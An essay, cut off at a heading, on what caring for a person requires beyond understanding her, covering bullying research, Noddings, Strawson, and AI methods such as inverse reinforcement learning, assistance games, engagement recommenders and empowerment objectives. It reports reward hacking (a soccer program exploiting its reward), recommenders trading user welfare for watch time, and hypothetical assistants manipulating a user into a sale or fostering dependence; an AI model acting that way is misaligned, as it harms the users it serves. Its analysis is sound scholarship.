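Noddings also admits that teachers and parents sometimes know best. Pupils who work only for high marks are expressing a need that their schools have taught them, and many are unhappy. The teacher may have to revive an inferred need to learn for its own sake, which the same children expressed freely when they were small. Noddings recommends a conversation in which the teacher is willing to rethink what she inferred and the pupil to question what he wants. Some needs are hidden even from the person who has them, as when a child covers a fear of failure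 by acting indifferent. A carer has to guess at these needs, but Noddings says that once uncovered they belong to the child. The carer can then check the guess by whether the child recognises the need.

The end of Sinclair Lewis's novel *Babbitt* (1922) shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has really listened. Everyone in Babbitt's family has inferred that his son Ted needs a college degree, but Ted confesses that he would rather be a mechanic. Babbitt gives his enthusiastic consent, and Noddings calls this a lovely example of rethinking an inferred need. But Babbitt explains his consent by saying that he has never done a single thing he wanted to in his whole life. He may have heard his son, or he may have seen in him a second chance for himself. He would consent either way, but if Ted later decided that he wanted the degree after all, only a father who had heard him would take it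 well.

A carer can also be pushy and still be listening. Katz discusses the film *Stand and Deliver*, in which the mathematics teacher Jaime Escalante confronts the father of Ana, one of his best pupils, because the father is about to take her out of school to work full-time. The father is offended at being told how to run his family, but he eventually lets her return to class. Escalante was presumptuous toward the father, but he was defending Ana's own stated wish to become a doctor.

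### Children who understand and bully

If an accurate picture of other people were enough for caring, the people who understand others best would also be the kindest. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by studying theory of mind in school bullies. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel, and to use this to predict their behaviour.

One research tradition portrays the aggressive child as socially inept. Its main model, which Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge published in 1994, divides a child's response to a social situation into six steps. The child notices cues, interprets them, chooses a goal, thinks of possible responses, selects one and acts. An error at any step can lead to aggression. If another boy knocks over his drink, for example, an aggressive child is more likely than other children to assume the boy meant to do it.

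Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham doubted that this described the leaders of a group of bullies. According to Monks's (2000) thesis, they argued that a ringleader has to organise a gang, pick a suitable victim and find a time and place where adults won't notice, all of which should require skill at reading minds. In 1999 they tested how well 193 children aged seven to ten understood the thoughts and emotions of characters in stories, and compared the scores with each child's role in bullying. Ringleaders scored higher than their followers, the victims and the children who defended victims, and victims scored lowest.

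Later results were mixed. Monks found no such advantage among bullies aged four to six. Camodeca and Goossens reported in 2005 that bullies had deficits at each of Crick and Dodge's steps. Failows Neyestani (2010), in *Clarifying the Relation between Bullying and Social Cognition*, studied 18 second-grade pupils and found that those identified as bullies by both teachers and classmates had high theory-of-mind scores, while those identified only by classmates had low scores. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the difference suggests that some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers decide who is a bully.

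A much larger sample came in 2022, when Imuta, Song and colleagues combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents in *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates*. They reported each association as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The correlation between bullying and theory of mind was −0.04 for understanding emotions and −0.003 for understanding beliefs and intentions, and neither differed reliably from zero. Bullying was associated with lower empathy, with correlations of −0.18 for sharing other people's feelings and −0.14 for understanding them, as measured by questionnaire. Imuta and colleagues conclude that bullies in general are neither "oafish" nor especially "skilled manipulators".

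The 1999 result does not hold for bullies in general. A minority may still be skilled at understanding others, and their high scores may cancel out the low scores of children who lash out because they feel threatened. Even so, understanding is not enough, since the combined data include many children who understand others about as well as their classmates do and hurt them anyway.

What these children lack is less certain. A correlation of −0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in bullying (0.18² ≈ 0.032). The studies also measured empathy with questionnaires and theory of mind with tests, so Imuta and colleagues could not tell whether bullies differ in empathy or only in how they and the adults around them fill in questionnaires. They point out that people's ratings of how well they understand others' emotions explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in their scores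 on tests of that understanding. They suggest that the questionnaires may instead measure how much a child wants to understand. If they are right, children who bully can take another child's point of view but have little desire to do so.

The children who defended victims scored higher on every measure, and defending correlated with theory of mind at 0.24 to 0.27. This fits the idea that helping requires an accurate picture of other people, because a defender has to notice that someone is in trouble and work out what would stop the bully. But popularity may explain part of the correlation, since children who read minds well tend to be popular, and a popular child can stand up to a bully at less risk.

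A smaller study, *Ringleader Bullying* (2013), looked directly at how theory of mind might serve different ends in 100 psychiatric inpatients aged 10 to 15. Better theory of mind went with more ringleader bullying among the more narcissistic patients and with less among the less narcissistic. Psychiatric inpatients are an unusual group, and a correlation can't show that narcissism led patients to use the skill to bully. Still, the pattern fits the view, which Failows Neyestani describes, that theory of mind is a neutral tool.

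### Empathy in the hunt

In *The Dark Side of Empathy* (2015), the anthropologists Nils Bubandt and Rane Willerslev use the term "tactical empathy" for entering deeply into another person's point of view in order to deceive or kill them. Such cases make it harder to say, as someone who agrees with Noddings might, that bullies merely know what their victims feel, whereas a carer feels it with them.

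One of their cases comes from the Yukaghir, an indigenous people of north-eastern Siberia with whom Willerslev lived and hunted. A hunter stalking an elk wears an elk-hide coat with the hair outward. He covers his skis with the smooth skin of an elk's legs, so that they sound like an elk moving through snow, and he sways as he walks. The elk takes him for another elk and approaches, and he shoots it. To do this well, he has to sense how he appears to the elk from moment to moment. He must also keep his own purpose in mind, because if he became wholly absorbed in the elk's point of view, he would no longer be hunting.

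Their other case is a forged letter that circulated in North Maluku, in eastern Indonesia, in 1999. The letter, supposedly from a Christian leader, set out plans against Muslims and helped start violence between the two communities. The forger had to imagine how a Christian leader would sound to frightened Muslim readers, and therefore what those readers already feared.

One could object that the hunter never received the elk in Noddings's sense, since receiving is supposed to lead to motivational displacement and he shot it. But this makes the motive part of what "receiving" means, so anyone who raises the objection already accepts that sensing another's point of view is not enough without the motive. A better objection is that nobody knows how much of an elk's experience a man can share. The forger's case avoids this difficulty, though it relies more on imagination than on shared feeling.

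In 2025, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to help make AI safe, proposed a mechanism that would explain how the same shared feeling can lead to either compassion or spite. In his hypothesis, an observer who notices someone else's pain briefly simulates a little of it. Other brain circuits register that the feeling belongs to someone else, and whether that person is a friend or an enemy. A friend's pain then feels bad to the observer and her relief feels good, while an enemy's pain feels good.

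The proposal is a hypothesis about how such circuits might work, and evidence that people can be both spiteful and kind doesn't favor it over its rivals. It would explain why people who know exactly what will hurt can be especially cruel. It also raises the question of whether compassionate people help a friend for the reward they get from the friend's relief, which the psychologist Daniel Batson designed experiments to test.

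### Ways of regarding the same person

Some philosophers think the difference between using a person and caring for her lies in how one regards her. Marilyn Frye, in her essay *In and Out of Harm's Way* (1983), contrasts an arrogant eye with a loving one. A man with an arrogant eye sees everything in relation to himself, as either for him or against him. If a woman does not serve his purposes, he concludes that something is wrong with her. Someone with a loving eye knows that the other person is independent. To know her, he has to consult something besides his own will, interests, fears and imagination, so he looks, listens, checks and asks questions. Frye does not want him to be selfless, and she thinks he has to know his own interests well to tell them apart from hers.

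Frye's contrast fits the overprotective father and the virtue carer very well, since their own wishes distort what they see. It fits a competent swindler less well, because he also looks, listens, checks and asks questions, and he easily tells Maria's interests from his own. Frye could answer that the swindler sees only what is useful to him and misses the rest of her. That is often true, but this is a gap in his knowledge. The systems advising Maria all have the same knowledge, and the contrast between the two eyes does not explain how the closing system would differ from the helping one if neither had any gaps.

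P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) distinguishes two attitudes that can rest on the same knowledge of a person. In ordinary dealings people take a participant attitude to one another. They feel gratitude, resentment, hurt and forgiveness because they treat what others do as expressing good will, ill will or indifference. They can also take an objective attitude, in which they see the other person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson observes that someone whose attitude is wholly objective can fight or negotiate with the other person, but cannot quarrel or reason with him. A tired teacher may stop arguing with a pupil and start handling him without having learned anything new about him.

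This captures much of what disturbed Noddings about the teacher who set out to make a boy love mathematics, and it also describes the system that keeps Maria company until she signs. But the objective attitude need not be manipulative. Strawson says that it can include pity and even some kinds of love, and a psychoanalyst may suspend ordinary reactions to a patient to help the patient get well. In Noddings's terms, the analyst has turned to planning and must know when to turn back. The participant attitude, meanwhile, can include malice. A man who resents his brother and wants him to suffer for what he did is treating him as a fully responsible adult. We can therefore use Strawson's distinction to tell whether someone is dealing with a person or managing her, but not whose good he is seeking.

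A carer's role matters as well as her attitude. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, declines to discuss his personal life and recommends that he look for help elsewhere. This reply would seem badly wrong from a chatbot that screens people for mental health problems, but it might be a sensible limit for a mathematics tutor or a financial adviser. So the right reply depends on the chatbot's role, even if the chatbot understands the user perfectly and aims at his good. Earp and colleagues also stress that the company providing a chatbot is a third party that shapes the relationship. If the company sets up a tutoring chatbot to keep lonely users talking, the chatbot may use its picture of them for the company's ends.

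### Wanting something for her sake

Neither Frye nor Strawson explains what it is to seek someone's good. The usual explanation starts with what is good for Maria and treats caring about her as wanting those things for her. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall reverses the order by defining what is good for Maria as what one should want for her, for her sake, insofar as one cares about her.

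Darwall's view makes sense of people who don't care about themselves. A man in a deep depression may see that treatment would be good for him but feel that this gives him no reason to have it, because he thinks he isn't worth the trouble. On this view, what is good for him depends on what someone who cared about him should want for him, not on what he now wants for himself. The word "should" also allows for carers who get things wrong. The overprotective father may, out of real concern, want his son to stay at home, but if the boy needs some independence, that isn't what the father should want for him. Caring doesn't make the father right, so he still has to find out what his son needs.

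One objection is that the definition is circular. Wanting something for Maria's sake seems to mean wanting it because it is good for her, so Darwall would be explaining her good in terms of itself. He replies that concern for a person is a psychological state that we can recognise without first having the idea of welfare. Someone who sees a child about to fall, for instance, can be concerned for the child without thinking about what makes a life go well.

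The reply is plausible, since we recognise concern in young children who could not explain what welfare is. But the definition still depends on what one *should* want, and concern alone doesn't settle that. Two people who both love Maria may disagree about the house, and Darwall's definition explains what they disagree about but not who is right. Whether or not Darwall has the order of explanation right, the helping system, unlike the closing system, aims at something for Maria's sake.

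### One's own shoes

Parents and teachers often ask a child who has been unkind how she would feel if someone did that to her, hoping that understanding will lead to concern. Noddings thinks this question encourages projection, as does the Golden Rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. She would rather we treat others, as nearly as possible, as they would like to be treated.

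Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (2025), compares the Golden Rule with a method he finds in the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. Someone following the Golden Rule imagines himself in another's place and tries to transfer his concern for himself to that person. Mengzi's method starts with the concern a person already has for someone else and extends it to others. In Mengzi's best-known example, King Xuan sees a terrified ox on its way to slaughter and spares it. Mengzi tells the king that a man who can pity an ox can pity his suffering subjects, and urges him to extend his kindness to them. To do so, the king needs to notice that his subjects are suffering as the ox was, but he doesn't need to imagine being one of them.

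Schwitzgebel favours extension partly because it requires less imagination. To put himself in Maria's shoes, a young adviser has to decide which of his own traits to keep. He is only projecting if he keeps his own tastes, but to take on her tastes, her grief and her habit of agreeing, he must already know everything he was trying to find out. Extension also seems more ethically attractive because it doesn't treat self-interest as the natural starting point for caring about others.

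The evidence on bullies is another reason to prefer extension. Many bullies can work out what their victims feel, so asking them to imagine it may add little. But extension provides concern without a picture of the person. The adviser may think of his own mother, whom he already wants to be safe and happy, see that Maria is in much the same position, and come to want the same for her. If his mother was miserable in a big empty house, he is also likely to assume that Maria is, so he will have to ask her.

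## From predicted choices to a person's good

A program cannot directly observe what is good for Maria, but it can record what she chooses. Most attempts to make machines helpful try to infer what a person wants from such records. Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes these attempts as a gradual move toward caregiving, though he thinks they still fall well short of it.

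### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Christian begins with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes a reward function, R, which gives a number to each combination of a state of the world, s, and an action, a. The program then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

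R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Christian compares the designer to a manager who sets incentives and the program to a subordinate who follows them, often too literally. In the 1990s, two graduate students rewarded a soccer-playing program for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to vibrate its paddle against the ball to collect the reward many times a second. Children exploit rewards too. When the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, she tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again. Christian observes that parents use rewards as a short-term tactic, not as the foundation of their care.

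Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, works backwards from a person's actions to a reward function. The program searches for a function that would make those actions the best ones available, although many different functions may fit. It then adopts that function as its own and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize it. Researchers at Stanford used this method to train a radio-controlled helicopter to perform stunts, using human pilots' attempts as examples.

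Because people make mistakes, many versions of the method assume only that people choose better actions more often. In one common formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Maria picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that tea is worth one unit more to her than coffee, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73.

Christian finds the beginnings of care in this method, because the program takes on someone else's goal. Children do the same at 18 months, when they spontaneously help an adult who is trying to open a door with their hands full. But the method works only for things people can demonstrate, which is a problem if the person who needs help is too frail to move. Carers also give help that nobody has asked for or modelled, and they sometimes refuse requests.

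### Assistance games

A helper should not simply adopt another person's reward function. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a robot that watched people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want them to have coffee. They also object that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if no robot were there to learn. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would work more slowly, explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is.

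Their alternative now usually goes by the name of an assistance game. A human and a robot act together and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's action, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The two of them do best if they maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

From the start, the robot aims to get the human what she wants, and it has to learn what that is as it goes along.

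One of their examples concerns office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore chooses partly to inform the robot, giving up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

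This improves on copying her reward function. The robot's model of the person consists of its beliefs about θ, and new evidence can change those beliefs without changing the robot's aim. But the aim is to give her what she wants, and the game assumes that she knows what she wants and that her wants never change. Noddings's pupil, who hides a fear of failure behind indifference, may not know his own θ.

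Later work has made the games more practical. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve them that also allows for humans who are not fully rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends them to building in the video game Minecraft. In its user study, 16 people each built the same structure alone, with each of two trained assistants, and with an expert human helper. The researchers showed the participants what to build, so the assistants had a definite goal to discover, whereas Maria may not yet have one when she asks whether to sell her house.

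Another method relies on people's ability to recognise what they can neither specify nor demonstrate. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred answers the robot could do a backflip. Companies then applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to chatbots, paying raters to compare answers. Christian describes the result as a third-person form of care, because the chatbot gives the answer that a focus group would approve of most. The user's own good influences the answer only so far as it affects that approval.

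### The gambler and the bowl of chips

Christian's example of a compulsive gambler shows a problem with inferring what people want from what they do. He goes to the casino night after night, so a program that infers a reward function from his behaviour will assign gambling a high value. If it then helps him get what it has inferred he values, it becomes an "enabler". An assistance game has the same problem if the robot infers θ from the same visits. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, traces the problem to the assumption that people's choices reveal what they truly want, which makes addiction "axiomatically impossible".

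Lehman illustrates this with a simulated agent that wanders around a grid, looking for squares that meet needs such as shelter and belonging. It returns to the most attractive square it remembers and normally stays until the need is met. In one version, he adds squares that are very attractive but satisfy the need for belonging slowly, so the agent has to stay on them longer. A program that measured value by time spent would rate these squares highly, even though they serve the agent badly.

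Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a mathematical account of how this could happen on a platform designed only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

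In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each item on the platform is worth v on average to her reflective side, but she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, her reflective side wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks her impulsive side and she moves on to the next one without thinking. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

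A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, she gains v − W per item. In the second she has had enough but stays until an item fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. So

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit at all.

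Suppose Maria watches videos in the evening, with v = 2 and W = 1, and a recommender can show her any of three feeds.

| Feed | q | p | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening tips | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 + 1 = 5 videos | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Cliffhangers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 + 3 = 7 videos | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| An excellent gardening series | 0.833 | 0.5 | 6 + 1 = 7 videos | 6 − 1 = 5 |

At first the recommender can show Maria only the tips or the cliffhangers. It starts with her overall average of six videos a night, so it predicts six for either feed and alternates between them. Each prediction differs from that feed's true average by one video, and her net benefit averages 2 a night. The recommender then learns the correct averages, five videos for the tips and seven for the cliffhangers. Because it uses session length as a measure of her happiness, it now shows her cliffhangers every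 night, and her net benefit falls to 1.

The harm to Maria came from treating her viewing time as a measure of her good. The better predictions did not harm her by themselves, since the recommender could have used them to show her gardening tips every night. Viewing time can't correct the mistake, because the excellent series would hold her for the same seven videos a night as the cliffhangers do, yet leave her five times better off.

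Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can adjust only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. For Maria's cliffhangers, that setting is p = 0.8, at which she watches eight videos and gains nothing overall. If the platform makes them any more moreish, she quits. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts after a period in which they seemed delighted by every measure.

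### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger for two minutes or engage in other ways. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

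Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings vary). But for political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the alternative. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.37. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

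The study supports a narrow claim, that the political content most likely to hold people's attention differs from what they say they want. It does not support the view that engagement ranking makes everything worse, since users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers looked at a single moment for each timeline. They did not measure whether anyone's life went better or worse.

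Asking people what they want also has side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Someone who wanted to understand her political opponents might be worse off with this feed, even though she had chosen it tweet by tweet.

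Chatbots may have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines the preference models that developers build from raters' comparisons and use to train assistants. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit responses that could weaken a user's control over her own life. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the one that a preference model scored highest. The preference model sometimes favoured a disempowering answer when a better one was available, perhaps because people like such answers in the short term. Artificial prompts can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

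### Grounds for refusing what someone wants

If people sometimes choose what is bad for them, a carer will sometimes have to resist their choices. Christian considers four grounds for doing so, but a carer who overrides people too readily could also use any of them as an excuse.

A carer may have aims of her own. A parent's desire that her child not be electrocuted outweighs the child's desire to put something metal into a socket. Christian sees a communal version of this in chatbots that refuse to help build a bomb, since the refusal reflects what the company, the state or the raters prefer. Such aims are a good reason to protect other people but a poor reason to overrule Maria for her own sake, because the system that tried to close her sale also had its own aims.

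The carer may instead appeal to the person's future self. Adults are often grateful that their parents limited the sweets they ate as children, and the Time Well Spent movement of 2016 urged social media companies to serve what users would endorse afterwards. The teachers Noddings describes, who told pupils "Some day you'll thank me for this!", made the same appeal. But a powerful carer can cause the gratitude it predicts. If an assistant gradually became Maria's only company, by spring she might well be thankful that it had discouraged her from moving near her sister.

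When a person's goals conflict, a carer could try to serve the higher ones. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, connects this idea to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of what people want to want. This approach suits a gambler who wishes he could stop, especially if he has asked the casino to turn him away. But the reflective desire is not always the better one. Someone with anorexia may want, on reflection, to be rid of the appetite that helps keep her alive. Kleinberg and colleagues' model counts only the reflective side's preferences as the user's own, so it would favor her wish to be rid of her appetite.

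Finally, a carer may rely on an objective idea of well-being. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain systems, so a person can want something intensely without enjoying it much. This ground could apply even to a gambler who does not want to stop and never will. It also gives the carer the most power, because nothing the gambler says can count decisively against it. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", a Machine looks after everyone in small underground rooms and destroys unusually strong infants at birth. The narrator explains that an athlete would have yearned for trees to climb and could never have been happy there. Christian concludes from the story that care has to accept people as they are.

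A carer who is unsure which ground applies can still prefer interventions that the person can undo. Advising Maria to wait until morning relies on a guess about her future self, but she can ignore the advice, and if the guess is wrong she can usually still sell on Monday.

### Widening what a person can do

Some researchers have tried to build assistants that keep people's options open without inferring their goals. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues trained agents to increase a person's empowerment, her ability to affect her surroundings through her own actions. They estimated this by simulating random moves and measuring how widely the outcomes varied.

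Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for more complicated settings. Their assistant maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where s⁺ is a future state and I is mutual information, which measures how much the person's present action reveals about that future. Suppose that she has four doors, uses each equally often, and finds a different room behind each. Her choice of door then determines where she ends up, and the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot blocks the corridors so that every door leads to the same room, it falls to zero. A good assistant, on this view, moves obstacles out of her way wherever she happens to be going.

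Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. In a cramped kitchen, a simulated human scored 91 with an assistant using the method, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the human's reward. In another layout, the scores were 72, 59 and 60. Acting on a poor guess about someone's goal can therefore be worse than acting at random. But no real people took part, and a better method of inferring goals might have narrowed the gap.

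They also prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals are not spread this way, and Myers and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, so an assistant that tries to maximize their options might obstruct them from becoming parents. It might also obstruct marriage, promises and most other commitments, which people value partly because they rule things out.

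*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is. The assistant learns to write the predictable part, such as routine code, and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use it than an ordinary assistant that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

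This reverses the recommender's use of prediction, since uncertainty about what the person will do becomes a reason to leave the choice to her. The approach makes good sense for routine code. But Ellis and colleagues suggest extending it to assistants that act automatically when the person would predictably have done the same. An assistant that followed this rule would accept the offer for Maria's house on her behalf, because she will predictably accept it and the rule treats predictable choices as unimportant.

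Helping one person can also leave someone else worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 small grid worlds. They counted how often the assistant left the bystander with less control than an assistant acting at random would have. An assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps did so in 27 per cent of layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment and in 96 per cent when it inferred the user's goal. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. An objective that counted both people's empowerment often helped the bystander but significantly reduced the user's reward.

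In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) include everyone from the outset. They measure a person's power by how many possible goals she could reach and how reliably, so someone who can choose among eight outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. They then combine people's scores in a way that favours those with the least power. They argue that an assistant with this objective would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, but so far they have analysed only simplified situations.

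Christian thinks care should empower people until they no longer need it. Myers and colleagues' measure doesn't capture this independence, because it calculates what a person can do while the assistant is there. Forster's main character, Vashti, can summon food, medicine or conversation by pressing buttons. She would score well as long as the Machine kept working, although she can do very little without it.

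All of these methods still use some picture of the person. Myers and colleagues' assistant learns which futures tend to follow from her actions, and Ellis and colleagues' assistant needs an estimate of what she will write next. Heitzig and Potham's assistant does not infer her actual goals, but it needs a model of how she would act under each of many possible goals. A less detailed picture is sometimes enough to help, as it is for someone handing out water after an earthquake. Such an assistant would have good reason to advise Maria against signing on Sunday night. By Monday, however, it might favour the sale because cash can buy many things, and it would have no way to detect that she could not bear to leave the garden.

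## A test case in medicine: predicting what a patient would choose

An adviser can ask Maria how much her garden means to her, but doctors often have to treat people who cannot answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman who went into cardiac arrest at home. Medical staff revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

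Medicine has two standards for deciding on behalf of such a patient. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate (the person who decides, usually a relative) tries to choose what the patient would have chosen if she were able. Under best interests, the surrogate tries to choose what is best for her overall. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that the patient's preferences matter under both standards. The two can still conflict. If a woman has always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, substituted judgement counts against a transfusion that would save her life, while a doctor who thought only of her health would give it.

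*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. Someone could answer the counterfactual question correctly without caring about the patient, so medicine is a good place to find out what caring adds to an accurate prediction.

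### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they ask people who can still answer. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, researchers in a typical study describe a situation such as a coma after a major stroke and ask the patient whether she would want a ventilator or resuscitation. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers.

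In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

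Random guessing would get 50 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, so the relatives' 68 per cent accuracy is better than chance, but achieving it may not require much knowledge of the individual. If 68 per cent of patients would refuse a ventilator in some scenario, a stranger who guessed "no" for everyone would do as well as the relatives.

Some mistakes probably come from relatives' own wishes. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compares 218 patients with their relatives. About 52 per cent of the relatives prioritised prolonging life, against 37 per cent of the patients. More of the patients cared about staying independent (88 per cent against 65) and about not being a burden (75 against 59). In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's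 wishes and tried to put their own aside, but could not do so entirely. Noddings would recognise this as projection.

Other surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. This doesn't explain the 68 per cent figure, because the studies behind it explicitly asked for predictions. But it suggests that in real decisions, some relatives knowingly choose something the patient would not have chosen, because they think it is better for her.

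Patients' changing preferences also limit how accurately anyone could predict their choices. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that roughly 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Even with a perfect record of what S wanted at 24, a prediction of what she would want at 26 might be wrong.

### From group averages to a model of one patient

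Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, they wanted to survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would learn how these answers correlate, then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment. For S, it might predict that most young women with her background would refuse tube feeding. Rid and Wendler meant the prediction to help her family and doctors decide together.

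Ten years later, Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version, which they call the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model, meaning that they would continue its training on a smaller, specialised set of texts, here texts by or about the patient. These could include her emails, blog posts, health records and conversations with doctors. While she was well, she could also have answered questionnaires or made choices in invented medical dilemmas. If she had done none of this, her relatives could supply what they knew. Developers could give the medically relevant texts more influence by training the model on them more times.

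The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want and how she would want others to reach the decision, such as how much say her family should have. It would also estimate how certain she was and how strongly she felt. For S, it might predict from her own writing that she would probably want to keep living with a feeding tube, even if most women like her would not. Where the law gives relatives authority, they would decide how to use the prediction. Ideally, the patient would have agreed to all this in advance.

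*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that such a model is unnecessary if people can read the evidence themselves, and unhelpful otherwise. But few families could read ten years of someone's email in the week before a decision. A model that found the few relevant messages would be useful even if nobody trusted its prediction.

### What the tests found

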